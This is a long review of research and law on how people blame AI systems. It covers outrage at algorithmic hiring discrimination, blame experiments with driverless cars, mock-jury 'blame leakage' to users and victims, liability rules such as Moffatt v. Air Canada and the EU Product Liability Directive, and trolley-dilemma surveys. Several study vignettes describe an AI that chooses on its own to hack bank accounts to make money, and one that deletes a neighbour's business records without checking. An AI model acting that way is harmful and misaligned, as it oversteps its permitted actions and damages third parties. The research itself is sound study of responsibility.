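The other main case of leniency is discrimination. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, based their scenario on a recruitment program that Amazon scrapped because it marked down women's applications. In one experiment, 770 people read that a technology company hired almost no women because its first screener gave them low ratings. Outrage at the discrimination averaged 73 points out of 100 when the screener was a human and 61 when it was an algorithm.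 Bigman and colleagues call this difference the algorithmic outrage deficit, and also found it for discrimination by race and by age.

They attribute the gap in outrage to motive. Participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than the human (59 points against 75), and this difference statistically accounted for the whole gap. People also praised a company less for hiring many women when an algorithm, rather than a human, had favoured them. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, report that praise generally depends less on intention than blame does, but that people still admire a helpful act more when it comes from a real wish to help.

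### Can a correct belief let a company off?

The people in these experiments were not obviously mistaken. A screening program has no dislike of women in the ordinary sense, and Bigman and colleagues do not call the outrage deficit irrational. If anything, 59 out of 100 is a high prejudice rating for software. The deficit is worrying because outrage moves people to protest and punish unfair conduct. An algorithm can also screen far more applicants than one recruiter can, so the discrimination that provokes less outrage may do more damage.

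People can be less outraged by an algorithm's decision without being less outraged at the company. Bigman and colleagues asked 458 people how they felt about the company before and after telling them about the discrimination.

| Outrage at the company (0 to 100) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm screened applicants | 24 | 65 |
| A human screened applicants | 11 | 60 |

The researchers stress that outrage rose less in the first row. But a company faces the final level of outrage, which was slightly, though not significantly, higher for the company with the algorithm. People had disliked the use of an algorithm from the start. In a further experiment, participants judged two discriminating companies side by side and were about 5 points less negative about the one that used an algorithm. The gap was larger when Bigman and colleagues asked men whether the company was liable for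 *intentional* discrimination, a question to which motive is plainly relevant.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) gives another reason to doubt that companies escape blame. Across three experiments with 1,153 people, unfair or harmful decisions increased blame for an AI system's designers and users but had little or no effect on blame for the system. In line with the path model, participants apparently found no culpable motive in the machine and so blamed the people who built and used it.

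People who correctly believe that an AI system had no bad motive put too little pressure on the organization using it if they stop there. Even if a hiring program has no intent to discriminate against women, the employer still had a duty to check its results and could have done so in an afternoon by comparing the ratings of men and women. Knowing about AI does not guarantee that people consider this duty. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger outrage deficit.

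Telling people about the programmers does change their reaction, though not always usefully. When Bigman and colleagues told participants that the algorithm came from a firm known for treating women badly, they were as outraged as they were at a human recruiter. When told that it came from a firm run by women that paid everyone equally, participants were much less outraged than they were at an algorithm of unknown origin. The rejected applicants had suffered the same discrimination in every version. A regulator who waited for public anger before acting would therefore be lenient with firms that had a good reputation, whether or not they had tested their software.

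### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict comes from comparing the machine with different people.

| Who is compared | Machine's rating minus the human's (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| AI that chose to hack, and the user who asked it to make money (Carro and Lagnado) | +24 |
| AI that hacked on orders, and the user who gave them (Carro and Lagnado) | −39 |
| AI that chose to hack, and a person who chose to hack (Carro and Lagnado) | −20 |
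| Self-driving car and taxi driver, cause of the crash unclear (Stojilović and colleagues) | +4 |
| Car and human sharing control, both at fault, first experiment (Awad and colleagues) | −17 |
| The same, representative US sample (Awad and colleagues) | −3 |

The first and third rows concern the same AI doing the same thing. People blamed it more than a user who had made an innocent request, but less than a human who had done the same thing as the AI. A newspaper could therefore truthfully report either that people blame AI more than humans or that they blame it less.

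Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, propose a simpler rule that people blame an agent for breaking a norm, whether the agent is a human or a machine. In their experiments, which used stories about driving, medicine and war, 628 participants blamed agents that broke a norm more than agents that followed it, and this effect did not differ between humans and machines. The rule fits the first row of the table, where only the AI did anything wrong, and the crashes in which one driver swerved into a pedestrian.

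Meier and colleagues' rule does less well when both parties break a norm. In the second row, the user and the AI both took part in a theft, and people mostly blamed the user. Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, so that an AI ordered a person to hack the accounts. The human got about 87 points of blame whether giving the order or carrying it out, and the AI got 57 and 47. Meier and colleagues studied humans and machines that acted independently, whereas a user who gives an exact order controls the AI, and a supervising driver has a duty to watch the car. Their rule is probably a good guide to who gets blamed when one party is at fault, but when several are, it must also account for control and supervision.

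Blame also depends on how much the observer knows. Stojilović's participants judged the car more harshly only while they were guessing what had happened. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed machine drivers more than human ones across simple, novel and complex situations, and assigned the most blame for mistakes in simple situations. Observers may assume that a machine should never get an easy case wrong, and drop that assumption when they learn what happened.

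Describing an AI system as human-like has less consistent effects. Bigman and colleagues described the same hiring algorithm to one group as a mathematical process and to another as "just like a human", with tastes and opinions. The second group rated the algorithm as more prejudiced (60 versus 46), but outrage was 52 in both groups. Their analysis suggests that perceiving more prejudice made people angrier, while the human-like description otherwise made them more forgiving, and that these two effects cancelled out.

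Describing the AI as two components had a larger effect. When Carro and Lagnado described it as a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, blame for the user fell from 50 points to 28, though the user had made the same request. Again, the two groups came from separate experiments. If the result holds up, a technical account of an accident that lists every component could make the humans involved look less responsible, even if it contains nothing in their defence.

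Finally, people may mean something different by "blame" when they apply it to a machine. *Crossed Wires* reports six studies in which people blamed an artifact that did what it was not supposed to do, and concludes that they were using the word in a broad, not specifically moral, sense. A driver can blame the brakes in the same way. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes participants who insisted that an AI driving assistant was only a tool and still held it partly responsible for what the driver did. A high blame rating is therefore poor evidence that someone believes a machine has values. Lima and colleagues also found a difference that averages hide, which is that people who see machines as suitable targets assign them as much blame as anyone else, while people who don't mostly assign them none.

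### Handing over the decision

If using a machine reduces blame, people have a reason to hand morally awkward decisions to machines. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, found that users of driverless cars got less blame than drivers who caused the same harm, and that soldiers who handed their duties to robots got less blame than soldiers who acted in person. As the humans became less involved, blame moved to others.

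Some of that leniency is fair, since a passenger who cannot steer has less control than a driver. The hacking stories show more clearly what a delegator can gain. A user who ordered the AI to hack bank accounts got as much blame as a person who did the hacking on an AI's orders. But a user who asked only for money got 50 points of blame, while a person who chose to hack in response to the same request got 94. Delegating reduced blame only when the user left the method open. A manager who suspects that the most profitable method is illegal could therefore benefit from setting a target without asking how the AI will meet it, though this may not protect her if an investigator asks what she expected the AI to do.

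Awad and colleagues worry that drivers might learn not to correct a car's mistakes so that the car gets blamed. They also mention a suspicion that some judges rely on risk scores when they release defendants before trial, because they can put some of the responsibility on the score if a defendant commits another crime. Joo cites experiments by Dong and Bocian in which people who had made decisions with an AI took responsibility for the good outcomes and blamed the AI for the bad ones. According to the title of Dong and Bocian's paper, people do this for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's, which suggests that blaming the AI may convince the person doing it more than it convinces anyone else.

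People who benefit from delegating a decision to an AI may not have delegated it for that reason. A manager may use a hiring program because it is cheap and discover only later that it makes a convenient excuse. An experiment could test people's motives by letting them either make a harmful but profitable decision themselves or give it to an AI, and varying whether anyone else would learn who had decided. People who delegated only when others would find out would probably be protecting their reputations. Those who also delegated when no one would find out might be sparing themselves guilt, and a rule that only required companies to disclose their use of AI would do little to stop them.

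## What happens to that blame when jurors and judges assign liability?

Participants in an experiment can blame a machine as much as they like. In a lawsuit, blame determines who pays, and a court cannot order an AI system to pay because it is not a legal person. Jurors who think the AI was at fault must either drop that part of the blame or assign it to someone else.

### How negligence law divides fault

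Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. In the United States, a victim who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. A surgeon who operates without washing his hands is at fault if the patient dies of an infection that washing would have prevented. Several people, including the victim, can be at fault for one injury, and a jury then assigns each of them a percentage of the fault.

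States turn those percentages into money in different ways. Suppose a victim loses $100,000 and the jury finds her 10% at fault, a company 20% and one of its customers 70%. Under comparative negligence, she can recover $90,000, which is her loss minus her 10% share. Under contributory negligence, which a handful of states still use, she recovers nothing if she is at fault at all. Many states take a middle position, barring recovery only when the victim's share reaches 50% or 51%.

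States also differ on what each defendant owes. Under proportionate liability, the company pays only $20,000, so if the customer has no money, the victim doesn't get the rest. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole $90,000 from the company.

In real trials, nobody asks jurors how much they blame the AI, so nobody can see where that blame goes. For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to look for what they call blame leakage, in which fault that people first assign to an AI system shifts to the user or the victim instead of the deployer.

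### Four accidents and three verdicts

The participants were 199 US adults with at least a bachelor's degree. They learned three tests for legal fault, which cover lack of care, causation and foreseeability. Each then judged two of four stories. In every story, a victim lost $100,000 and sued both the person who used an AI system and the company that developed and deployed it.

| Story | What happened | Verdicts that gave the AI some fault |
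|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan cloned an influencer's voice with AI and other software, and a scammer used one of the recordings to get a ransom from her husband | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition ignored the AI's advice to see a doctor and was harmed by fasting, which a friend had suggested | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel, and the AI later reproduced long excerpts for other users | 39.6% |
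| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked the AI to fix his website, and it deleted a neighbour's business records from their shared server | 37.1% |

Participants gave three verdicts on each story. They first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned two rules for turning fault into money and could revise their percentages while a calculator showed what each party would pay.

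About 36% of participants assigned the AI some fault in at least one story. They did this much more often in the manuscript and data-loss stories, where the company's product had contributed to the harm, so they were evidently paying attention to the facts. Their percentages also broadly followed the path model of blame. When two parties had both caused harm unintentionally, the one with the greater duty and ability to prevent it got at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with about 58% if the percentages had been shuffled at random.

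Participants who blamed the AI had different views of the company behind it. One gave the AI 65% of the fault because it had deleted the files without checking first, and saw no reason to blame its maker separately. Another also blamed the AI but pointed out that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it to. The first participant seems to have focused on the AI's choice without considering whether the company should have made it ask for permission.

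### Measuring the leak

To say that blame has leaked, one has to decide where it should have gone. Nguyen and colleagues use two benchmarks. The absolute benchmark gives the AI's entire share to the deployer, much as an employer must answer for an employee's mistakes at work. If the AI's share in the first verdict was *a*, then:

absolute leakage = rise in the victim's share + rise in the user's share = *a* − rise in the deployer's share

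The proportional benchmark scales up the other three shares so that they keep their relative sizes. American courts usually use this method to divide the share of a defendant who is bankrupt. Each party's benchmark is:

benchmark share = 100 × share in the first verdict ÷ (100 − *a*)

Proportional leakage is the victim's and user's combined share of liability in the second verdict minus their combined share under this benchmark. A negative number means the deployer ended up with more than its scaled share.

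Three participants gave the same first verdict on the leaked manuscript: 10% to the author who lost his book deal, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the editor who used the AI, and 15% to the AI. The absolute benchmark for the first three is therefore 10, 55 and 35. The proportional benchmark is about 11.8, 47.1 and 41.2. Their second verdicts were quite different:

| Second verdict (victim, deployer, user) | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage | Author can recover |
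|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 55, 35 | 0 | −8 | $90,000 |
| 12, 47, 41 | 8 | 0 | $88,000 |
| 25, 30, 45 | 25 | 17 | $75,000 |

In the last row, the author's share rose by 15 points and the editor's by 10, for an absolute leakage of 25 points. That exceeds the AI's original 15 because the deployer's share also fell by 10. The author's share is 13.2 points above the proportional benchmark and the editor's is 3.8 above it, or about 17 together. On a $100,000 claim under comparative negligence, the author recovers $15,000 less than he would if the deployer had absorbed the AI's share, and about $13,200 less than under proportional scaling.

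Participants blamed the AI in 97 verdicts that the researchers could analyse. By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of them (73%): to the victim alone in 23, the user alone in 31, and both in 17. By the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%), excluding two verdicts in which the AI had all the fault, which left nothing to scale. Both counts ignore very small changes.

The 73% figure assumes that the deployer should take all of the AI's blame, a view Nguyen and colleagues do not fully commit to. A juror who only scales up the remaining shares, like the one in the middle row, counts as leaking even though she is no more lenient toward the company than before. The 27% figure is better evidence that some jurors let the company off.

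But the proportional measure can also miss leakage. Suppose a juror gives the AI 65% of the fault, the victim 25%, the user 10% and the deployer nothing. Scaling leaves the deployer at zero and raises the victim to about 71%. Proportional leakage is zero, yet the victim's compensation has fallen from $75,000 to about $29,000, and in a state with a 50% bar she would get nothing. The measure is reliable only if the juror's first opinion of the deployer was correct, and blaming the machine may have distorted that opinion.

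The study also had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI included both times, so some of the changes may only reflect participants reconsidering their first answers. Comparing these participants with others who never had the option of blaming the AI would match a real trial more closely. The participants also worked alone, while jurors deliberate together.

People blame users of driverless cars as well as users of chatbots. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (2024) found that people hold the occupants of driverless cars responsible for accidents because they expect occupants to foresee the risks of using such a car, not because they think occupants are in control. If jurors reason the same way about generative AI, they may blame a user just for choosing to use it.

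### Blaming a machine without seeing a mind in it

If people blame an AI because they see a mind in it, those who see more mind should blame it more. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, this relationship was at most weak. The fault participants assigned to the AI had a correlation of 0.12 with the agency they saw in AI systems and 0.11 with the experience they saw in them. Both true correlations could easily be zero, and the data rule out values as high as 0.3.

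This counts against the view that overattribution explains why jurors blame machines, and it contrasts with Joo's finding that people who saw more mind in an AI gave it more of the responsibility. The difference may be partly due to the questions, because Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems that participants use in daily life, not the fictional one that had deleted the files. Two-thirds of participants also gave such systems a zero for both pain and pleasure, which left little variation in experience ratings to correlate with anything.

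Still, the result fits other evidence that people blame machines in a broad sense that doesn't require a mind. If they do, a judge who told jurors that an AI has no intentions or feelings would probably do little to stop them from shifting blame to it. Telling them which company is responsible for what the AI did would be more useful.

### Would joint and several liability help?

Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrow change to American law. If several parties carelessly deployed or used generative AI and unintentionally caused one indivisible harm, they would be jointly and severally liable. Nevada and Oregon, which normally use proportionate liability, already make this kind of exception for some environmental harm.

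The exception would matter most when the user is poor. Suppose the editor in the last row of the table has no money. Under proportionate liability, the author could collect only the company's 30%, or $30,000. With the exception, the author could collect $75,000 from the company. He would still lose the $15,000 that leaked to him, because a victim's own fault comes off the award first. As Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, the exception would not help in the 23 verdicts in which blame leaked only to the victim. It also would not help if the jury found that the deployer had done nothing wrong.

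The rule could also be harsh on companies. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the victim has 19% of the fault, the deployer 1% and the user 80%, yet the deployer could have to pay $81,000. The researchers accept that the rule might slow innovation by small firms but think the stronger incentive to prevent and insure against harm is worth it.

Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* describes the lawsuit over a 2019 crash in Florida, in which George McGee's Tesla, running on Autopilot, went through a stop sign at about 60 miles an hour and killed Naibel Benavides. The verdict in August 2025 assigned 67% of the liability to McGee and 33% to Tesla, so Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $42.5 million. Under joint and several liability, Tesla could have had to pay the full $129 million.

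A more direct remedy would be to count the AI's conduct as the deployer's. American courts already do something similar with employees. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury gave an employee 19% of the fault and the employer 45%, and the court added the two together. A judge in an AI case could tell jurors at the start that whatever the system did counts as the company's act. This would protect victims from leakage and from users who cannot pay. It would need an exception for harm that the user ordered, since a company should not automatically take the blame when a customer tells its AI to break into a bank account. One participant in Nguyen and colleagues' study suggested the idea unprompted, writing that if a machine cannot be held accountable, "its creator should bear the burden," but the study did not test such an instruction.

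### Do jurors bend the facts to help a victim?

Under joint and several liability, finding a rich company 1% at fault can be enough to make it pay for everything. One worry is that a juror who sympathizes with the plaintiff might invent that 1%. The last stage of the experiment tested this by teaching some participants a rule with a threshold, such as joint and several liability or contributory negligence, and teaching others only rules without one.

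Only 10 of the 258 verdicts (3.9%) from participants who had learned a threshold rule crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the other group. With all four rules pooled, learning one raised the chance of a verdict on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points, a small but statistically significant effect. None of the rules had a significant effect by itself.

Participants who did cross a threshold rarely mentioned money. One lowered the victim's fault for the data loss from 50% to 49%, just enough to restore his compensation, and called it "a small adjustment". Another raised the deployer's fault for the leaked manuscript from 10% to 51%, the exact point where it might have to pay for everyone. This participant had assumed that the company gave the editor reason to think the manuscript would be safe, which the story did not say.

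Nguyen and colleagues infer that jurors would be unlikely to abuse their proposed exception, but the evidence for this is thin. For joint and several liability, the estimated effect was 0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −6.4 to 7.5. The researchers also showed participants their earlier answers, which may have encouraged them to stay consistent, and did not tell them whether the user could pay. American courts generally keep such evidence from juries too, but a real juror can guess that a technology company has more money than a freelance editor.

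### Judges and the driverless taxi

A driverless taxi has no driver to share the blame, so if it hits a pedestrian who sues the taxi company, any fault the judge finds in the machine falls on the company. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) studied such cases with 967 judges, nearly all of them trial judges, at training conferences in the United States and Canada.

In one experiment, 531 judges from Minnesota, Ohio and Texas read about a taxi that had hit a jaywalking woman while she was glancing at her phone. The taxi was either self-driving or driven by a person, and light reflecting off a mirrored building had fooled the car's sensors or the driver's eyes. The judges read that the two kinds of taxi had similar accident rates. On average, they assigned the taxi company 52% of the fault if the car drove itself and 43% if a person was driving.

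The difference could decide the case, because in these states a pedestrian who is more at fault than the defendant recovers nothing. She would have won some compensation from 67% of the judges who read about the self-driving taxi and 51% of those who read about the human driver.

In Minnesota and Texas, the researchers also varied the driver's name to suggest a white man, a white woman or a black man:

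| Driver | Average fault of the taxi company | Judges who gave the company at least half the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | 52% | 67% |
| Bonnie | 47% | 60% |
| DeShawn | 43% | 49% |
| Brad | 39% | 43% |

The self-driving car did significantly worse than Brad and DeShawn but not significantly worse than Bonnie. Judges were also significantly more likely to assign the company at least half the fault when Bonnie was driving than when Brad was. Since the accident was the same in every version, the gap between Bonnie and Brad seems to reflect a stereotype about women drivers. This makes it more plausible that prejudice also contributed to the result for the self-driving car.

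There are, however, reasonable grounds for treating the car differently. Glare can surprise a driver, but a manufacturer can spend years testing for it, and a weakness in one car's sensors probably exists in the whole fleet. Rachlinski and Wistrich accept that the judges may reasonably have thought this way. They did not ask what kind of mind, if any, the judges saw in the car, so the experiment does not show that judges treated it as a careless agent.

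The result of their other experiment is harder to defend on those grounds. In it, 436 judges had only to set damages for a pedestrian's pain and suffering. They all read about the same injuries and were told that the taxi company had accepted full liability. About a fifth declined to name a figure, many saying they needed more information. The average award was $330,000 if the car drove itself and $256,000 if a person drove it.

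A few very large awards affected those averages, and the median was $100,000 in both groups. The clearest difference was at the bottom of the range, where 6% of judges awarded nothing in the self-driving case and 13% awarded nothing in the human one. An analysis designed for such uneven data still found that the type of driver had a significant effect. The gap was large among judges who identified as Republicans ($365,000 against $172,000) and small among Democrats ($430,000 against $409,000).

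The company's wealth cannot explain the difference, since the same company owned both kinds of taxi. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that some judges may have imagined the driverless taxi crashing at a higher speed, because human drivers often brake at the last moment. Others may have used the award to punish a defendant they thought more blameworthy, although damages for pain and suffering are supposed to depend on the injury. The researchers favour bias as the explanation but think it might fade as people get used to driverless cars, which were still mostly experimental when they wrote.

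These results differ from those of Nguyen and colleagues, whose mock jurors sometimes let the company off, because the cases offered different parties to blame. The judges could choose only between a company and a pedestrian, while the mock jurors could also blame a user, and most of the shifts in blame in their verdicts involved the user. A company that sells a tool for others to operate therefore has more opportunity to escape blame than one that runs the machine itself.

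### Paying for a crash that someone else caused

Makers of driverless cars may also face liability when their car was not at fault. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, De Freitas and colleagues studied how people judge such accidents. People focus on the occupant's lack of control. They imagine the occupant at the wheel and conclude that he or she would have avoided the crash, even if another driver caused it. They therefore think the technology stopped the occupant from protecting himself or herself, and they hold the car's maker more liable than they hold either the driver or the maker of an ordinary car in the same position. People who distrust driverless cars are more likely to reason this way.

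Jurors often compare the car with an imagined driver who is unrealistically good. The fair comparison is with an ordinary driver, subject to the usual delays and distractions, who in many cases would have crashed too. But if the car had two seconds to swerve into an empty lane and its software never evaluated that option, a juror has good reason to ask why, no matter who caused the danger.

This reasoning could affect many claims, because driverless cars are often in crashes that others cause. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined crash reports and found that driverless cars were unlikely to have struck another vehicle or to have been the main contributor to a crash. People can also assign this kind of blame without crediting the car with motives, because they are thinking about what the human could have done.

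Marchant and Bazzi (2020) predicted that juries would be hard on these companies because a lawyer can argue, in almost any crash, that the automated car should have avoided it. They expected larger and more frequent punitive damages, which courts add to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. In the Benavides case, punitive damages made up most of the $243 million verdict against Tesla. But the jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver, much as participants in the experiments by Awad and colleagues blamed the human more when human and machine had both made mistakes.

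A company's advertising may also affect how much people blame it. Stewart and Gallegos (2025), in *What would I see in court?*, surveyed 403 people in the United States about self-driving cars that misread road signs while the driver failed to notice. They then asked how respondents' blame of the manufacturer would change if its commercials had said that drivers could ignore the road and do other things. In three of the four scenarios, more than half said they would blame the manufacturer more. People are not always good at predicting their own reactions, so comparing people who had and hadn't seen such a commercial would provide stronger evidence. If the answers are accurate, though, a company that encourages customers to overestimate its system may face greater liability in court.

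### How the law treats the AI's share

Legislators and courts have started to deal with companies that blame their AI. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

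Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline also said that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal answered that he had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal thus blamed the airline rather than the chatbot or Moffatt, although a small-claims decision does not bind other courts.

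California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, writes part of that reasoning into law. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But the law expressly lets defendants offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. A company can still argue, for example, that the user gave careless instructions or that the victim should have made a backup. The law does not say who should bear the AI's share of the blame, so the leakage that Nguyen and colleagues measured could happen under it.

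Colorado's law is more specific about who shares the fault, but it covers fewer cases. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the 2026 statute that replaces the state's earlier AI Act applies to claims under state anti-discrimination law in which an automated system materially influenced an important decision. It divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. If an employer's hiring software unlawfully rejects women, for example, the employer and the software company would each be liable for its share. The statute takes effect on 1 January 2027.

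The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes furthest in protecting victims from disputes over who was to blame. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Nguyen and colleagues note that no American state has enacted such a rule for AI products. Under the directive, when two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any one of them.

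Under the directive, the maker of a defective AI product owes an injured person the same compensation even if a third party, such as a user who gave the product careless instructions, contributed to the injury. The maker can still argue that the victim was at fault, and national law may reduce or cancel the award on that ground.

The directive covers only some harms, mainly injury, damage to private property and the loss of data not used professionally. It does not cover purely financial losses. Of the four victims in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the family that paid a ransom, the author who lost a book deal and the shopkeeper who lost business records would therefore have no claim. The man who damaged his kidneys suffered a harm the directive covers, but he would probably lose too, because the AI's diet was safe and came with a warning to see a doctor.

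## Do people demand too much safety of driverless cars?

Governments have to decide how safe a driverless car must be to use public roads, and customers have to decide whether to ride in one. For years, though, much of the public debate was about whom such a car should kill when it cannot save everyone. People who picture the car making that choice may demand more safety from it than from a taxi driver.

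### Machines that choose whom to kill

The debate draws on the trolley problem, a thought experiment that goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot. In its best-known version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and pulling a lever would divert it to another track, where it would kill one. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) replaced the trolley with a driverless car in six online surveys in the United States. In one, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, approval was only 23% when the sacrifice would save a single pedestrian.

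Participants were much less keen to own a car that minimised deaths. When they imagined riding with a relative, their median likelihood of buying one was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that put its passengers first. Their median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 21 if the law required it to minimise deaths and 59 if there was no such law. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the law could cause more deaths than it prevented if it delayed a safer technology.

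The idea reached a far larger audience through a website called the Moral Machine, which opened in June 2016. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) showed visitors pictures of a car that could either stay on course or swerve, killing a different group each way. Each session had 13 of these dilemmas, and the researchers varied nine factors across them, including the victims' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

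For each factor, the researchers calculated how much it changed a character's chance of survival, averaged over everything else. For age, the calculation was:

ΔPr = probability of sparing the young − probability of sparing the old = 0.49

When visitors had to choose whether the car would spare a young group or an old one, they chose the young about 75% of the time. They also strongly preferred sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Their preferences for sparing women and fitter people were weaker.

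The strength of these preferences varied by country. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in one made up mostly of Latin American countries and places with French influence. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly. The sample was very large but self-selected, and not all participants were serious. The computer scientist Toby Walsh said in *EXPERT REACTION*, a 2018 collection of comments from Scimex, that he had deliberately tried to kill as many people as possible when he took part.

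### How a car plans a path

A typical driving system plans its path without starting from a list of possible victims. It uses its sensors to locate nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and predicts where each might be over the next few seconds. It then generates many candidate paths and gives each a score that rises with the risk of a collision, closeness to other people, harsh braking and delay. The car starts along the path with the lowest score, and the system repeats the process several times a second.

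Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist, and its planner uses a very simple formula:

cost = W × probability of a collision + seconds of delay

W is the weight that the engineers have given to avoiding a collision. The numbers below are invented.

| Path | Collision risk | Delay | Cost if W is 1,000,000 | Cost if W is 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 1 in 100,000 | 0 seconds | 10 | 1 |
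| Slow down and pass wide | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 seconds | 4 | 3.1 |
| Stay behind | 1 in 5,000,000 | 20 seconds | 20.2 | 20.02 |

The car slows down and passes the cyclist at a wide distance if the weight is larger, and squeezes past if it is smaller. The formula doesn't include the cyclist's age or income, and in all likelihood nobody gets hurt on any of the three paths. In the Moral Machine, by contrast, somebody always dies, and exactly who will die is known in advance. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this certainty is technologically unrealistic.

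Some newer systems have no such formula. According to *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* (2026), "end-to-end" driving models learn mainly by copying behaviour. If the drivers in the training data often squeeze past cyclists, the car may do so too, even though no engineer has chosen a value for W.

### Where values enter

Somebody at the company makes a moral decision about how much extra risk to a cyclist is acceptable to save a passenger three seconds. The cyclist bears most of that risk but has no say in it. The company's engineers may hold a deliberate value about this trade-off, even if the car does not.

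In *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan defend trolley dilemmas as simplified models of this kind of trade-off. Each manoeuvre shifts risk only slightly between passengers and others, but the shifts become visible over millions of miles. Bonnefon and his colleagues imagine one car model that kills two pedestrians for every passenger killed and another that kills seven, and ask whether regulators should step in. Many regulators have already banned bull bars, the metal grilles on the front of some cars, because they harmed people outside the car.

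This is a good defence of asking who bears the risk, but it does little to justify asking about sex or social status. Regulators could learn what they need from injury figures for passengers, cyclists and pedestrians. They might also test whether a car detects children later than adults, since that would put children in more danger even if nobody intended it.

Ordinary driving raises other questions of value. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* used a trolley dilemma, but notes that such cases exaggerate the moral decisions these cars will face. It suggests studying how aggressively a car should overtake, or whether it should speed for a passenger with a serious medical condition. In the experiments reported in *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), people trusted driverless cars less than human drivers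 after the same illegal manoeuvre. A driverless car that crosses a solid line to let an ambulance pass may therefore lose the public's trust, even though staying in its lane may block the ambulance.

### Do people want cars to rank lives?

The Moral Machine did not let visitors say that a victim's age or sex should make no difference. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) gave some of their 2,352 British and American participants that option. Among those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women. When participants could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did so.

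In a published reply, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues pointed out that the first two options contained the word "kill" but the third did not. An equally accurate wording of the third would have been that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had tried a less flattering wording in a second experiment, and on half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first experiment.

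The reply also reported new data from 585,531 Moral Machine visitors, who had used sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with the middle meaning that both groups should be treated equally. The middle was the most common choice for sex, fitness and social status, but visitors still mostly favoured the young over the old. Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier choices, which may have kept some people from moving it to the middle.

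The two teams agree more than their exchange suggests. Both found that people want cars to save more lives and that most people, when asked directly, don't want cars to consider sex, fitness or status. Even with the less flattering wording, 92.6% of participants in Bigman and Gray's experiment wanted cars to ignore sex, while 53.1% wanted them to spare people who were obeying the law. The main remaining disagreement is about age.

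In *Deliberately prejudiced self-driving vehicles elicit the most outrage* (2021), De Freitas and Cikara found that people were angrier at a car that deliberately killed an elderly person to spare a child than at one that killed a child without regard to age. People can evidently prefer to save the child and still object to a machine that acts on that preference. The result also fits the research on hiring, in which an algorithm provoked less outrage than a human because people saw less prejudice in it. A car that selects its victim by age does appear to be prejudiced.

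In *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (2023), Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues added a "no preference" option to dilemmas that varied only the number of people and the colour of the traffic light. Their 406 participants chose it 18.9% of the time. The researchers conclude that such surveys are unsuitable for directly setting policy. Their result only weakly supports that conclusion, since people did express a preference in four cases out of five.

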